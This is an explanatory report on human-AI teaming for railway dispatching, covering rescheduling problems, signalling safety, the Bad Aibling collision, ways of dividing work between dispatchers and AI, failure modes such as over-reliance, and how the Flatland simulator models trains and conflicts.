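# Human-AI teaming in rail traffic control and how to test it

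## What do rail dispatchers decide, and what keeps trains from colliding?

Rail traffic control staff work around the clock to direct trains over a shared network safely and, as far as possible, to the timetable. When there are no disruptions, the timetable settles most questions in advance. When a train breaks down, a signal fails or a delay grows, staff must decide within minutes which train goes first, which one waits and which one takes another track. Railways call this rescheduling, and several, including the Swiss Federal Railways (SBB) and Germany's Deutsche Bahn, are looking into artificial intelligence (AI) that could help with it.

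In human-AI teaming, a person and an AI system contribute to the same decisions and adjust to each other. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work in a railway control room. The AI system could propose ways to resolve a disruption, and the person could check them against priorities or local facts that the system lacks. Alternatively, the person could propose and the system could check. To find out whether such teaming works, its developers need a testbed, meaning the simulator or live data, scenarios, screens, participants, measures and rules that make up a trial.

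### Dispatchers and signallers

The dispatcher oversees traffic on a line or in a region and decides the order, route and timing of trains when the plan fails. The signaller sets routes and signals in a smaller area and carries out the dispatcher's decisions. Job titles differ between countries, and in a small signal box one person may do parts of both jobs.

*DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes how signallers and dispatchers work together at DB InfraGO, the Deutsche Bahn company that manages the tracks. Signallers handle the safety-related work in a small, clearly defined area. Dispatchers often watch a whole corridor and coordinate several signallers, usually by telephone. A dispatcher who wants a freight train to wait at the next station so that an express can overtake it has to phone the signaller there, and each further change of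 plan requires another call.

Software at DB InfraGO already detects conflicts between trains. Until recently it did not suggest how to resolve them, so dispatchers have relied on experience or on prepared plans for typical disruptions. Because the company has a legal duty to treat competing train operators equally, dispatchers may have to justify their choices afterwards.

### How one late train delays others

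A timetable gives every train a slot on each stretch of track. Planners separate the slots by the minimum time that safe running requires and, where they can, add a margin called buffer time.

Suppose that a stopping train should pass a junction at 10:00 and an express at 10:05, and that the signals require at least three minutes between them. The buffer is then two minutes. If the stopping train runs one minute late, the express is still on time. If it runs six minutes late and keeps its place, it passes at 10:06 and the express at 10:09, four minutes behind schedule. As long as the order stays the same, the second train's knock-on delay is the first train's delay minus the buffer, or zero if the buffer is larger:

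knock-on delay = max(0, delay of first train − buffer)

The dispatcher can also let the express go first. It then passes on time at 10:05, and the stopping train follows at 10:08, eight minutes late. The total delay falls from ten minutes to eight. The better choice depends on what lies beyond the junction. If the stopping train is due to meet another train on a single-track branch, that train must now wait too, and letting the express go first may add more delay than it removes. But if the express goes second, it may be held up behind the stopping train for the next thirty kilometres.

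Twenty either-or choices of this kind allow more than a million combinations, though many would be impossible or plainly bad. On heavily used lines, the choices also come closer together. Zieger and Richta note that buffers on such lines are often minimal, so delays spread quickly and widely. Looking far ahead has limited value because too much changes in the meantime. They consider a solution for the next 20 minutes sufficient in many cases, but a longer view necessary on single-track lines where passing places are far apart.

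### Conflicts and measures

Railway researchers have sorted the dispatcher's problems into four types since at least the 1990s. In the version that Zieger and Richta use, they are:

- track occupancy conflicts, in which two trains need the same section of track at the same time;
- schedule conflicts, in which a train deviates from its planned times;
- closed-track conflicts, in which a train's planned path leads over track that is out of use;
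- roster conflicts, in which one journey needs vehicles or staff that are still tied up in another.

ADA-PMB, the assistant that DB InfraGO is piloting, leaves out the last type, partly for lack of data. Dispatchers still have to account for it, because a train cannot depart while its driver is on another train that is running late, even if it has a good path.

The dispatcher has a fairly short list of measures against these problems. They can change the order of trains at a junction or let one train overtake another in a station. They can send a train onto a parallel track or a different line, move it to another platform, or make it wait. They can also slow a train so that it reaches a junction just as the junction becomes free, which avoids a full stop and a slow restart. If nothing else works, the railway cancels the train or turns it back early.

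Every measure a dispatcher takes inconveniences somebody. A platform change sends passengers through an underpass with their luggage, and a cancellation frees track for other trains but leaves passengers without the one they wanted. Mussi and colleagues describe the task as a trade-off between the punctuality of different trains, made with uncertain information. For example, nobody may yet know how long a broken-down locomotive will block the line. Dispatchers have to decide within minutes after an accident or a technical failure, but may have an hour or more for a known obstruction.

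### What keeps trains apart

None of these decisions moves a train directly. The signalling system sits between the dispatcher's plan and the track, and its purpose is safety rather than punctuality. *Railway Signalling Principles* (Pachl, 2021) explains the logic that signalling systems share across countries.

Engineers divide a line into sections, and under normal rules a train may enter a section only if no other vehicle is in it. The signals that protect junctions and stations show stop by default. To clear one, the signaller or an automatic route-setting system requests a route. A safety system called the interlocking then locks the points (the movable rails that steer a train onto one track or another) in the right position and prevents any conflicting route or signal from being set. The signal changes only once these locks are in place and detection equipment shows that the track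 is clear.

The detection equipment is built to fail safely. In a track circuit, a weak electric current flows through the two rails of a section to a detector at the far end. A train's axles short-circuit the rails, so the current no longer reaches the detector and the section counts as occupied. A broken wire also stops the current, so it delays traffic rather than hiding a train. Axle counters, the other common device, compare the number of axles that entered a section with the number that left it.

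Single-track lines need one more safeguard because trains run in both directions on the same rails. Once a train has a cleared route onto the single track, the interlocking keeps the opposing signals at stop until that train has come through. If a driver mistakenly passes a signal at stop, train protection equipment on the track triggers the train's brakes.

Dispatching decisions are separate from collision protection. A dispatcher who sends a slow freight train out ahead of an express causes a delay, perhaps a long one that spreads across the region, but the express will stop at a red signal behind the freight train. The same holds for bad advice from an AI system, as long as that advice can affect signals and switches only through a working interlocking.

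### When people take over the checks

That condition does not always hold. Railways have rules for degraded operation, when some of the equipment is out of action or unreliable and staff carry out its checks themselves. Some of these situations are routine. According to Pachl, certain maintenance vehicles do not reliably short-circuit the rails, so staff have to secure the signals around them at stop. Rust on the rails can prevent a track circuit from detecting even ordinary trains. Many railways therefore require at least one train per day or so over such a section. If none has run, the next must proceed on sight, slowly enough for the driver to stop short of any obstacle.

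When a signal will not clear, traffic cannot wait for a technician to arrive, so the signaller may authorise a train to pass the signal at stop after making sure by other means that the line ahead is free. In Germany the signaller can do this with a written order, by word of mouth, or with a substitute signal called Zs 1, three white lights in a triangle. The signaller's own checks then replace the technical proof that the track is clear.

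Telephone communication adds a risk of misunderstanding, because two people looking at different screens have to agree on the train, the place and the order of events. It also takes time. Zieger and Richta report that German dispatchers who receive advice from ADA-PMB must read it in one window, find the trains in another and then make a call. Under high stress, with many conflicts at once, they often do not get round to it. Such overload delays trains by minutes in normal operation, but it could lead to a collision in degraded operation, where a hurried or misheard agreement may be the only thing keeping two trains apart.

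### The Bad Aibling collision

On 9 February 2016, two regional trains collided head-on on a single-track line between Bad Aibling and Kolbermoor in Bavaria. Eleven people died at the time and a twelfth died two months later. The fullest account is *Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling* (2018), by Germany's federal rail accident investigators, the Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung.

The man on duty in the Bad Aibling signal box controlled three stations. News reports called him a dispatcher, but he set routes and signals, so he was a signaller as this report uses the term. The two trains were scheduled to pass each other at Kolbermoor. The eastbound train was about four minutes late, which the investigators did not consider a reason to move the meeting point.

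The signaller made the first error some time before 06:38, when he cleared the westbound train to leave Kolbermoor onto the single track. He wrongly believed that the trains would meet at Bad Aibling. He probably gave the clearance soon after 06:29 and then forgot he had done so. He soon noticed that the trains were due to meet at Kolbermoor and changed the eastbound train's platform track at Bad Aibling accordingly, but the exit signal at Kolbermoor stayed clear.

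From about 06:39 the dispatcher tried to clear the exit signal at Bad Aibling for the eastbound train. It stayed at stop because the interlocking had correctly locked the line for the westbound train, but he took this for a fault. He tried to release the lock with an auxiliary command, which had no effect. The same command at the neighbouring signal would have returned the Kolbermoor exit signal to stop. At 06:43 he showed the eastbound train a substitute signal at the station exit, and at 06:45 another at the next signal along the line. A driver who receives a substitute signal holds down a button while passing the red signal, so that the train protection does not apply the brakes. The eastbound train had therefore bypassed both technical barriers, the interlocking and the train protection.

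The signaller realised what he had done and placed an emergency call about 35 seconds before the crash. His telephone panel offered two kinds of emergency call, and he chose the one that went to track workers, so the drivers never heard it. The investigators concluded from the trains' positions and stopping distances that an emergency call to the drivers could have prevented the collision.

The dispatcher had been playing a game on his phone, against the rules. An expert told the court that he had played actively for almost 22 of the 31 minutes before 06:41, but had stopped by the time he gave the substitute signals. Human-factors specialists at the Technical University of Braunschweig, who analysed the accident for the investigation, judged that the game contributed directly to the mix-up over where the trains would meet. The Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung did not go as far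 as saying that he would have acted correctly without it.

Pachl (2019), in *Sicherheitsempfehlungen der BEU nach dem Unfall von Bad Aibling*, a trade-journal article on the investigators' recommendations, argues that distraction alone cannot explain why every remaining safeguard failed. Pachl teaches at the same university in Braunschweig, so this view is not fully independent, but details in the official report support it. On the neighbouring stretch of line, a cleared route lit up as a yellow band on the control panel. Between Bad Aibling and Kolbermoor the band stayed dark, and a small lamp near the buttons the dispatcher was using showed that the line was locked but not for which direction. A 1984 instruction had called for direction controls with proper indicators on such installations, but it set no binding deadline and nobody had fitted them here. The rulebook covered what to do about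 a fault but included no first step for establishing that there was one.

Critics abroad objected most to the substitute signal itself. Pachl notes that a signaller could bypass all the technical protection on his own responsibility with a single action, and the only technical consequence was that a counter advanced by one. Almost no other country allowed such a signal without also requiring the driver to run on sight. In 2018 the German infrastructure company, then called DB Netz, adopted two rules from Switzerland. When a signal will not clear, signallers must first assume that they have forgotten an operation or that traffic is the cause, and may suspect a fault only after ruling out both. The first train they authorise past that signal must run on sight. The investigators had also suggested a technical block on the substitute signal whenever an opposing train has a cleared exit onto the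 line.

The investigators put the signaller's workload at about 50 per cent, so overload played no part. Pachl sees the danger in underload, because attention drifts during quiet periods and errors become more likely when the person has to step back in. He observes that recent accidents caused by signallers' errors in Germany almost always happened at small, quiet posts. This is an expert's judgement and not a measured effect, since the article gives no count and quiet posts may also have older equipment. Still, it suggests that taking work away from people may not be enough to make control rooms safer, because an AI system that handles the routine cases could create quiet periods in places that never had them.

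The right plan at Bad Aibling was already in the timetable, so there was no hard rescheduling problem to solve. The error was in one person's understanding of the line, and a better algorithm for ordering trains would not by itself have corrected it.

### Why railways want help now

Railways want AI assistance mainly because their networks are congested. SBB alone handles about 11,000 train runs a day on some 3,300 kilometres of line. Zieger and Richta name rising demand and increased construction work as the problem at DB InfraGO. European governments want more passengers and freight on rail, but new track takes years to build, and construction closes existing track in the meantime. Dispatchers therefore have to resolve more conflicts between trains with less track available.

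The available software comes from two traditions, operations research and reinforcement learning. Operations research uses mathematical optimisation and search methods for planning and scheduling. Optimisation can provide a limit on how far an answer is from the best possible one, which helps a company that must show it has treated all train operators alike. However, computing time tends to grow faster than the number of trains and tracks, so large networks are difficult to handle. Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act in a simulation and rewarding good results. Most of the effort goes into training, and the finished program can then respond quickly, but its decisions are hard to explain. Zieger and Richta reject learning as the main method for DB InfraGO for that reason, though they were writing about their own optimisation-based product, which uses some machine learning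 to speed up its calculations. Mussi and colleagues, who are more hopeful about AI in general, also say that reinforcement learning has difficulty with large networks.

Neither kind of program can learn on trains carrying passengers, so developers start with a simulation, a computer model in which trains move, break down and block each other over time, and a bad decision harms no one. Flatland, an open-source railway simulator begun at SBB, appears most often in this field. A simulator also lets outsiders take part. A shared challenge is an open competition in which many teams solve the same published problems and the organisers score them all by the same rules. In a hackathon, which is shorter and less structured, small teams spend a day or a few days building a prototype for a given problem, then show what they have working.

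## How can the work be divided between a dispatcher and an AI?

Developers have to decide which parts of the dispatching work an AI system will do before anyone can test it. Resolving a conflict between trains takes four steps: noticing the conflict, proposing ways to resolve it, choosing one and carrying it out. Software can take over any of these steps or share them with the dispatcher. Four arrangements are common.

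| Arrangement | Who detects | Who proposes | Who decides | Who executes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual dispatching | Dispatcher, often with an automatic conflict warning | Dispatcher | Dispatcher | Signaller, on the dispatcher's instruction |
| Recommendation | AI and dispatcher | AI | Dispatcher, who accepts or rejects | Signaller, or the control system after the dispatcher accepts |
| Joint exploration | AI and dispatcher | AI and dispatcher | Usually the dispatcher, after checking options with the AI | Signaller or control system |
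| Supervised automation | AI | AI | AI, within priorities and limits that the dispatcher sets | AI, through the interlocking |

Much of the current thinking about these arrangements comes from AI4REALNET, a research project with EU and Swiss funding. SBB and Deutsche Bahn take part alongside operators of power grids and air traffic control. The 2025 article by Mussi and colleagues came out of this project. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into three modes: "AI-assisted full human control", joint decision-making and full AI-based control. In the first, the software gathers information and may suggest actions, but a person carries them all out. This covers both recommendation and manual dispatching with good displays. The modes overlap, since advice that an operator can accept, reject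 or modify also appears under joint decision-making. Leyli-abadi and colleagues add that no single division of work suits every industry or situation.

### An express behind a freight train

Suppose a freight train is approaching a passing loop, a short stretch of second track where one train can wait while another overtakes. The line climbs beyond the loop, and there is nowhere else to overtake for 30 kilometres. A late express is catching up. If the freight train goes first, the express loses another 9 minutes. If the freight train waits, it loses 14 minutes. The railway counts each minute of express delay double, so going first adds 18 penalty points and waiting adds 14. On these figures, the freight train should wait.

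Ten minutes ago the freight driver phoned the dispatcher to report that the locomotive was losing power, and nobody has entered the call in any system. If the train keeps rolling, it will almost certainly get up the climb. If it stops in the loop, it may stall soon after setting off again and block the line for an hour, which would add another 100 points. The expected total for making it wait is then 14 + 100*p* points, where *p* is the probability of a stall. If *p* is above 4 per cent, it is better to let the freight train go first.

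### Manual dispatching

Without AI, the dispatcher sees the express catching up, thinks of the loop, remembers the phone call and tells the signaller to let the freight train run. To do this, the dispatcher needs a detailed, current picture of the line and its trains, and the phone call is already part of it.

*Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024), an earlier AI4REALNET document, describes how experienced people decide in such jobs. They recognise a familiar pattern and act on it quickly, whereas novices compare options one by one. Pattern recognition usually works, but it can mislead. When an express is behind a freight train, dispatchers usually hold the freight train, and a busy dispatcher may do so before remembering the phone call.

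*Optimizing Rail Signaler Disruption Management* (Thomas-Friedrich, Michaelsen and Grippenkoven) describes how signallers must first understand what has happened in a disruption and then act quickly, while keeping control of the rest of their area. Dispatchers face similar demands over a larger area, and they may know little about how a late express will affect traffic two regions away.

### Recommendation

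DB InfraGO's ADA-PMB recommends measures and leaves the decision to the dispatcher. The company wants it to help most in stressful periods, but dispatchers currently often lack the time to use it then. Zieger and Richta expect communication with signallers to become much simpler once the recommendations appear inside the central control system.

In the example, a program of this kind recommends holding the freight train, which is the right answer for the data it has. To reject the recommendation for the right reason, the dispatcher has to know that the data did not include the locomotive's condition. The program's explanation may not reveal this. "The express saves nine minutes" accurately explains why the program recommended the loop, but it doesn't mention the locomotive's condition because the program had no data on it.

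*A Recommendation System-Based Framework for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration in Industrial Timetabling Rescheduling* (2026) describes the same difficulty in preventive maintenance scheduling, where a mathematically optimal plan may not match what the expert needs. It proposes involving the expert while the plan is still being developed.

### Joint exploration

In joint exploration, the dispatcher can ask the program what happens if a freight train goes first, or if it then stalls and blocks the line for an hour. The program works out the consequences for all the other trains, which the dispatcher could not do in the time available. The dispatcher raises the possibility of a stall, which the program would not have simulated on its own. This works only if the dispatcher knows which questions to ask and which effects the simulation leaves out.

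*Guided Exploration of Iterative Schedule Modifications* (2026) describes a tool of this type for planners who assign locomotives and other traction units to services. Planners can see how each candidate change would affect the main performance figures before they choose one. They can apply the change on the same screen, and the program updates the rest of the plan accordingly. They can also return to an earlier version and try a different change. But these planners work ahead of time, while a dispatcher has to explore options as the trains keep moving.

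### Evidence for and against the person's own idea

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes evaluative AI, or hypothesis-driven decision support. The program may narrow the options to a few plausible ones, but it does not have to recommend one. The person picks an option to consider, and the program gives the evidence for and against it. Conventional explanations mostly justify the program's own recommendation, so they offer little to someone considering a different one.

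Miller argues that experts tend to start from an intuition and then test it, and that a recommendation interrupts this process by fixing their attention on someone else's answer. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who made the best decisions chose an explanation early and then looked for evidence against it.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, turned the idea into a calculation. For a hypothesis *h* and a piece of information *x*:

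weight of evidence = log [ P(*x* given *h*) / P(*x* given not *h*) ]

A positive value supports the hypothesis, a negative value counts against it, and zero means the information makes no difference. Suppose the dispatcher wants to know whether the freight train would stall after a stop. In past records, 60 per cent of the trains that stalled on this climb had reported a loss of power, compared with 2 per cent of those that did not. The ratio is 30, and its natural logarithm is about 3.4. If one train in 500 normally stalls there, the driver's report of lost power raises the probability to about 6 per cent. That is above the 4 per cent threshold, so the freight train should go first. The calculation requires someone to enter the report and the railway to have records of enough stalls, which are rare.

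Le and colleagues tested the method on laypeople estimating house prices. It improved their decisions and reduced over-reliance, but led to slightly more under-reliance than ordinary recommendations did. The benefit to dispatchers is less certain. Miller considers evaluative AI best suited to infrequent decisions with time to explore, doubts that it would reduce mental effort, and concedes that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred an adviser who gives an answer to one who comments on their own ideas. But in experiments that Miller cites, participants least liked the designs that made them think hardest, and dispatchers handling several conflicts at once may well feel the same way.

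GridOptions, a tool already used in a power-grid control room, draws on this idea. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe how it offers operators several plans for preventing overloaded lines, with the advantages and disadvantages of each. Operators cannot yet enter their own plan for comparison, which is the central part of Miller's proposal. They also plan up to 24 hours ahead, so they have far more time than a dispatcher with a freight train a few minutes from the loop.

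### Supervised automation

In supervised automation, the program detects the conflict, chooses a solution and sets the routes. The supervisor reviews how well it performs and, according to Mussi and colleagues, adjusts settings such as the priority rules and the delay thresholds. The supervisor also has to recognise when the system needs retraining. One intermediate form is "management by consent", an idea from air traffic control, in which the software carries out its decision only after a person has approved it.

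In the example, the program sends the freight train into the loop, and the dispatcher may notice only when the train is already braking. The phone call helps only if the dispatcher can turn it into an instruction beforehand, such as "do not stop this train before the summit". If the settings apply only to whole categories of trains, the dispatcher would have to raise the priority of all freight traffic to protect this one train. A supervisor therefore needs to know how each setting affects decisions across the network, which is different from knowing what to do with two trains at a loop.

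The older kind of knowledge is still necessary for breakdowns. Leyli-abadi and colleagues require that a highly automated system can fall back to lower levels of automation after a fault, and that people can intervene in the finest detail. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, by Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, proposes a way to make this handover less abrupt. The person and the automation work in parallel from the start but at different levels. For example, the person may handle goals while the automation handles plans. When the automation can no longer handle the task alone, it requests the person's input instead of dropping the task. This is a design concept, and it depends on the automation detecting in time that it needs help.

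### A meaningful role for the dispatcher

Since the 1950s, engineers have divided work by listing what machines and people each do better. Under this approach, the AI would handle calculations and tasks that need speed, and the dispatcher would handle judgement calls and unusual cases. Mussi and colleagues also want to use the strengths of both, but they insist that the tasks left to the dispatcher must form a role that makes sense to the dispatcher.

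In their position paper, Mussi and colleagues base this on research into motivation at work. People are more engaged when they find their work meaningful, feel responsible for its outcome and learn how it turned out. They compare someone without such feedback to a long jumper who is never told the length of a jump. A dispatcher who approves recommendations all day without learning their effects is in a similar position. After letting the freight train run, dispatchers should be able to see what would probably have happened if they had held it.

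For highly automated control, the 2025 article proposes that the person act as a "director" who instructs several AI agents, which divide the detailed work among themselves. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, on the EU's research portal CORDIS, records that by September 2025 the project had developed agents that negotiate with one another under human supervision. The hope is that directing keeps people more alert than watching does, but that depends on how often there is anything to direct, and on a quiet line at night there may be very little.

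### Exploration and co-learning

Users generally cannot check an AI system's explanation of its own decision, so the AI4REALNET researchers prefer exploration, in which people try things out and see how the system responds. In a training session, for instance, a dispatcher could reduce a freight locomotive's power in the simulator and see whether the recommendation changes. If it stays the same, the dispatcher has learned that the program ignores engine power, and can keep this in mind when a driver phones to report a loss of power.

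Leyli-abadi and colleagues list two further kinds of support. "Animation" means prompting people to think, for example by asking whether a recommendation fits what they know. "Mirroring" means showing people patterns in their own decisions, such as a tendency to take more risks at the end of a shift. The 2025 article also suggests estimating operators' stress from physiological data so that the assistant can adapt to them. Staff might reasonably see mirroring and stress estimation as surveillance, depending on who else can see the data.

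In co-learning, the dispatcher and the AI both improve by working together. The dispatcher learns more about the network, the effects of their decisions on colleagues, the AI's limits and their own habits. The AI adjusts to the dispatcher's feedback. But if it records only that the dispatcher refused to hold a freight train, and not why, it may wrongly learn to favour freight on that line. The dispatcher therefore has to enter the reason, or the AI has to prompt for it, when the dispatcher may have other conflicts to resolve.

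In 2024, Mussi and colleagues knew of no working co-learning system that derived the AI's requirements from people's needs. CORDIS lists later work on adjustable autonomy and on inferring people's goals from their behaviour. Mussi and colleagues also acknowledge that few studies have measured how transparency affects response times, workload or situation awareness (how well a person knows what is happening, what it means and what comes next).

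### What to show, and when

The 2025 article recommends two methods for designing the interaction. The Joint Control Framework describes who does what over time, and Ecological Interface Design is used to decide what should be on the screen.

*A framework for describing interaction between human operators* (Lundberg and Johansson, 2020) introduces the Joint Control Framework because simple scales of automation do not fit real control rooms. Those scales tend to assume one automated system working at one level. Operators often have several systems that communicate poorly with one another, and a new system may add a window without replacing any existing ones.

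The framework sets out an episode on a timeline and marks the points where the person or the program can receive information about the process (perception points), choose what to do (decision points) or affect what happens (action points). The analyst also notes the level of each exchange, from the status of individual objects, through practical constraints, plans, trade-offs and goals, to an understanding of the whole situation.

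Suppose that the freight train will reach the loop at 10:12. The signaller has to set the route into the loop by 10:09 so that the driver sees the signals in time to brake, and the dispatcher's phone call takes two minutes. Power-grid operators have a rule for such cases:

last time to decide = deadline for the action − time needed to arrange it

The dispatcher must therefore decide by 10:07. A recommendation that appears at 10:06 leaves one minute, which is too little time to explore much. The levels also show a mismatch between the program, which offers a plan, and the dispatcher, whose objection concerns the status of one locomotive. A screen that shows only plans has no place for that objection.

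Ecological Interface Design starts with the limits that apply no matter who is in control, such as physical laws, operating rules and the purpose of the system. The designer then displays these limits so that people can see which actions are possible. In a dissertation at Delft University of Technology, Klomp applied the method to air traffic control and showed the remaining room for manoeuvre as "solution spaces".

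Dispatchers in Zurich can use a related display, according to railweb.ch's *The dispatcher's green band*. It is based on a time-distance diagram, which shows each train as a line, with time along one axis and distance along the other. Dispatchers can add a green band on either side of a train's scheduled line to show how far the train can deviate before it conflicts with another train or connecting trains stop waiting for it.

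An ecological display could also draw the AI's plan against the limits the AI assumed. The dispatcher in the example would then see that the plan assumes full power on the climb. In the position paper, Mussi and colleagues give a similar example from air traffic control, where a controller who sees traffic flowing badly in strong wind can check whether the AI has accounted for the wind. Such a display shows only the limits its designers thought to include, so the dispatcher may still need a way to add others.

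### How the teaming can go wrong

Researchers expect several kinds of failure in human-AI teaming, based mostly on experience with automation in aviation and industry. These failures arise from how people direct their attention and keep up their skills, so a more accurate AI system would not remove them.

**Over-reliance** means accepting advice that is wrong. The first answer people see tends to anchor their thinking, and they then look for information that confirms it. The dispatcher reads "hold the freight train", confirms that the loop is free and the express is late, and accepts the advice without checking the locomotive. After many good recommendations, dispatchers may stop checking. They may also miss a conflict because the program gave no warning. Explanations can make over-reliance worse, because people tend to accept advice more readily when it comes with reasons, even if it is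 wrong.

**Under-reliance** means rejecting advice that is right. A dispatcher is right to reject the advice about the freight train, but one who has seen the program make several such mistakes may lose trust in it and stop reading its recommendations or work around it. The railway then loses the good advice too, including advice about distant effects that the dispatcher could not have worked out alone.

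**Loss of situation awareness** occurs because dispatchers build their picture of the traffic partly by resolving conflicts themselves. A dispatcher who no longer resolves them has less reason to follow each train. When the freight driver phones, the dispatcher may not connect the loss of power with the loop ahead. If the program fails, the dispatcher has to work out where everything is before acting.

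Monotonous monitoring is tiring, and people's vigilance drops quickly when they watch a system that rarely requires them to act. Pachl's concern about quiet signal boxes applies here too. Monitoring can also be beyond people's abilities, since an AI system may use more information than anyone can check.

**Loss of skill** takes longer to develop. Dispatchers who seldom resolve conflicts get worse at it, yet the railway still relies on them when the automation fails, which is often when the situation is hardest. They also become less able to tell good advice from bad and more likely to accept whatever the program recommends, which gives them even less practice.

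### Speed and oversight

These failures could also be an argument for more automation, because dispatchers can't misjudge individual recommendations if they don't have to judge them. Traffic volumes also favour automation. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (2026) says that on networks with more than 10,000 journeys a day, even small disruptions can noticeably affect service. Germany has more than 40,000 journeys a day, and SBB plans to increase its capacity by 30 per cent by 2040. A program could weigh effects across regions that human dispatchers manage separately. It could also set routes without a phone call, which in the example would move the deadline for deciding from 10:07 to 10:09. But full automation needs programs that work in dense traffic, where reinforcement learning still scales poorly, according to the same paper.

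The main objection is that people may be unable to oversee decisions made at that speed. Suppose a program revises its plan every minute, changing ten train movements each time, and a person needs 30 seconds to check each change. The supervisor can then check only two of the ten changes before the next revision. Mussi and colleagues note that regulations such as the EU AI Act increasingly require human oversight, but that how far such oversight is feasible remains an open question.

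How much this matters depends on what the oversight is for. Because a working interlocking prevents collisions, the supervisor does not have to catch every mistake. A railway could let the program make small changes alone and require a person to approve cancellations or long diversions. It could also check a sample of decisions afterwards for unfair treatment of train operators. These measures would probably catch large or repeated errors, but they would not catch the decision to hold the freight train, which looks like routine overtaking in the data. To prevent that mistake, someone still has to take the driver's call and be able to tell the program about the locomotive before 10:09.

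## How does the Flatland simulator turn a railway into a test problem?

Developers can first try these arrangements in a simulator. SBB already had a detailed one that reproduced the physics of its trains and network, but Mohanty, Nygren and colleagues (2020), in *Flatland-RL*, describe it as too complex for quick experiments. They therefore built Flatland, which reduces the railway to a grid of squares and moves trains from one square to the next. Developers can then put ideas that work in Flatland through a harder test in the detailed simulator.

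SBB developed Flatland with Deutsche Bahn, the French national railway SNCF and AIcrowd, a company that runs online programming competitions. The Flatland Association now maintains it. Schneider (2025) reports in *The FLATLAND Framework* that Flatland competitions had drawn more than 1,000 participants and 4,000 submissions.

Researchers call the underlying task the vehicle rescheduling problem. In the version Li, Mirchandani and Borenstein described in 2007, an accident, a medical emergency or a breakdown disrupts a planned trip, and the operator has to reassign vehicles to trips while traffic continues. In Flatland, every train keeps its own journey, and the program decides its route, timing and place in the order. That covers most of what a dispatcher decides, but not roster conflicts. The problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly.

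### Cells, track pieces and timetables

Each square of the grid is a cell that can hold one train, and each train takes up exactly one cell, however long the real train would be. A train faces north, east, south or west. For each direction, the cell has four yes-or-no entries, which record whether the train can move into each of the four neighbouring cells. Together the sixteen entries form the cell's transition map. On a straight east-west track, a train facing east can leave only to the east. At a simple switch, a train entering from one side can go straight on or turn off, while trains entering from the other two sides have only one way to go.

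Flatland networks can be built from eight basic pieces and their rotations: an empty cell, plain track, two kinds of simple switch, a crossing, two kinds of slip (a crossing on which trains can also change track) and a dead end. A train entering any piece has at most two ways out. A grid of a million cells takes up only 1.9 megabytes. A generator can join the pieces at random, as long as every exit meets an entrance in the next cell, so researchers can train a program on one set of networks and test it on another.

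Each train has a starting point, a target, an earliest departure and a latest arrival. According to the Flatland Association's *Environment*, version 4.0.5 added intermediate stops with their own time windows, and bridges that let one train cross over another. A train can skip a scheduled stop, but it loses points for doing so.

### What happens in one time step

Time advances in equal steps. At each step the program gives every train one of five actions:

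- do nothing, so that a moving train keeps moving and a stationary one stays where it is;
- stop;
- go forward;
- turn left, where the track allows it;
- turn right, where the track allows it.

A train cannot reverse, except in a dead end, where it turns round. Flatland Association's *Source code for flatland.envs.rail_env* shows what the simulator then does:

1. It starts any new breakdowns.
2. It reads each train's action and works out the train's speed and next cell.
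3. It compares all the planned moves and holds back trains whose moves conflict.
4. It moves the other trains.
5. It calculates points and counts down the remaining time of each breakdown.
6. It checks that no two trains share a cell, and halts with an error if they do.

Flatland Association's *Source code for flatland.envs.agent_chains* contains the rules for conflicts between trains. If two trains are about to enter the same free cell, the one with the lower number in the program's list goes first, even if the other is a late express. If two trains in neighbouring cells are each about to enter the other's cell, both stop and the simulator marks them as deadlocked.

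In Flatland, trains running at the same speed can follow one another without a gap. An earlier rule processed trains one by one and left about a third of the cells in such a queue empty. Closing the gaps lets up to 50 per cent more trains through a junction in the same number of steps. Real trains need at least a braking distance between them, so a Flatland run is not a reliable guide to the capacity of an actual line.

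Speed is the fraction of a cell that a train covers in one step. In an example from AIcrowd's *Speed profiles*, a train with speed 1/4 needs four steps to cross a cell, and it must choose its exit when it enters. A faster train behind it has to wait. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* found that mixed speeds made the traffic easier to handle, although AIcrowd presents them as a main source of difficulty. When 80 trains all ran at full speed, about 64 were active at the peak. With mixed speeds the peak was about 46, because the longer timetables spread the trains out. So the number of trains alone is a poor guide to how hard a Flatland test is.

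Breakdowns begin at random and last for a random number of steps. A broken-down train blocks its cell, and the program cannot repair it. But the program can read exactly how many steps the breakdown will last, which dispatchers rarely know about a real locomotive.

### Two trains and a passing loop

Suppose a single track runs through cells 1 to 9, with a passing loop at cell 5, drawn here as one position with two parallel tracks. Train A runs from 1 to 9 and train B from 9 to 1, each at one cell per step. If nothing goes wrong, they meet in the loop at step 4 and both arrive at step 8.

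Now suppose B breaks down at the start and stands still for three steps. A reaches the loop on time, and the program has to choose between holding A there and sending it on.

| Step | B's cell if A waits | A's cell if A waits | B's cell if A goes on | A's cell if A goes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 7, deadlocked | 6, deadlocked |
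| 7 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 11 | 1 | 9 | 7 | 6 |

If A waits until B is inside the loop, A leaves at step 8 and arrives at step 11, and both trains are three steps late. If A goes on, the trains stand face to face in cells 6 and 7 after step 5. Neither can reverse, so they stay there until the simulation ends and block the line for every train behind them.

Flatland's rules would let A save one of those three steps. A train may enter a cell in the same step that another leaves it, so A could move onto cell 6 just as B turns into the other track of the loop. A real interlocking would need time to reset the points before A could leave. One possible remedy, mentioned in the source code, is a "release time" during which a cell stays closed after a train has left it.

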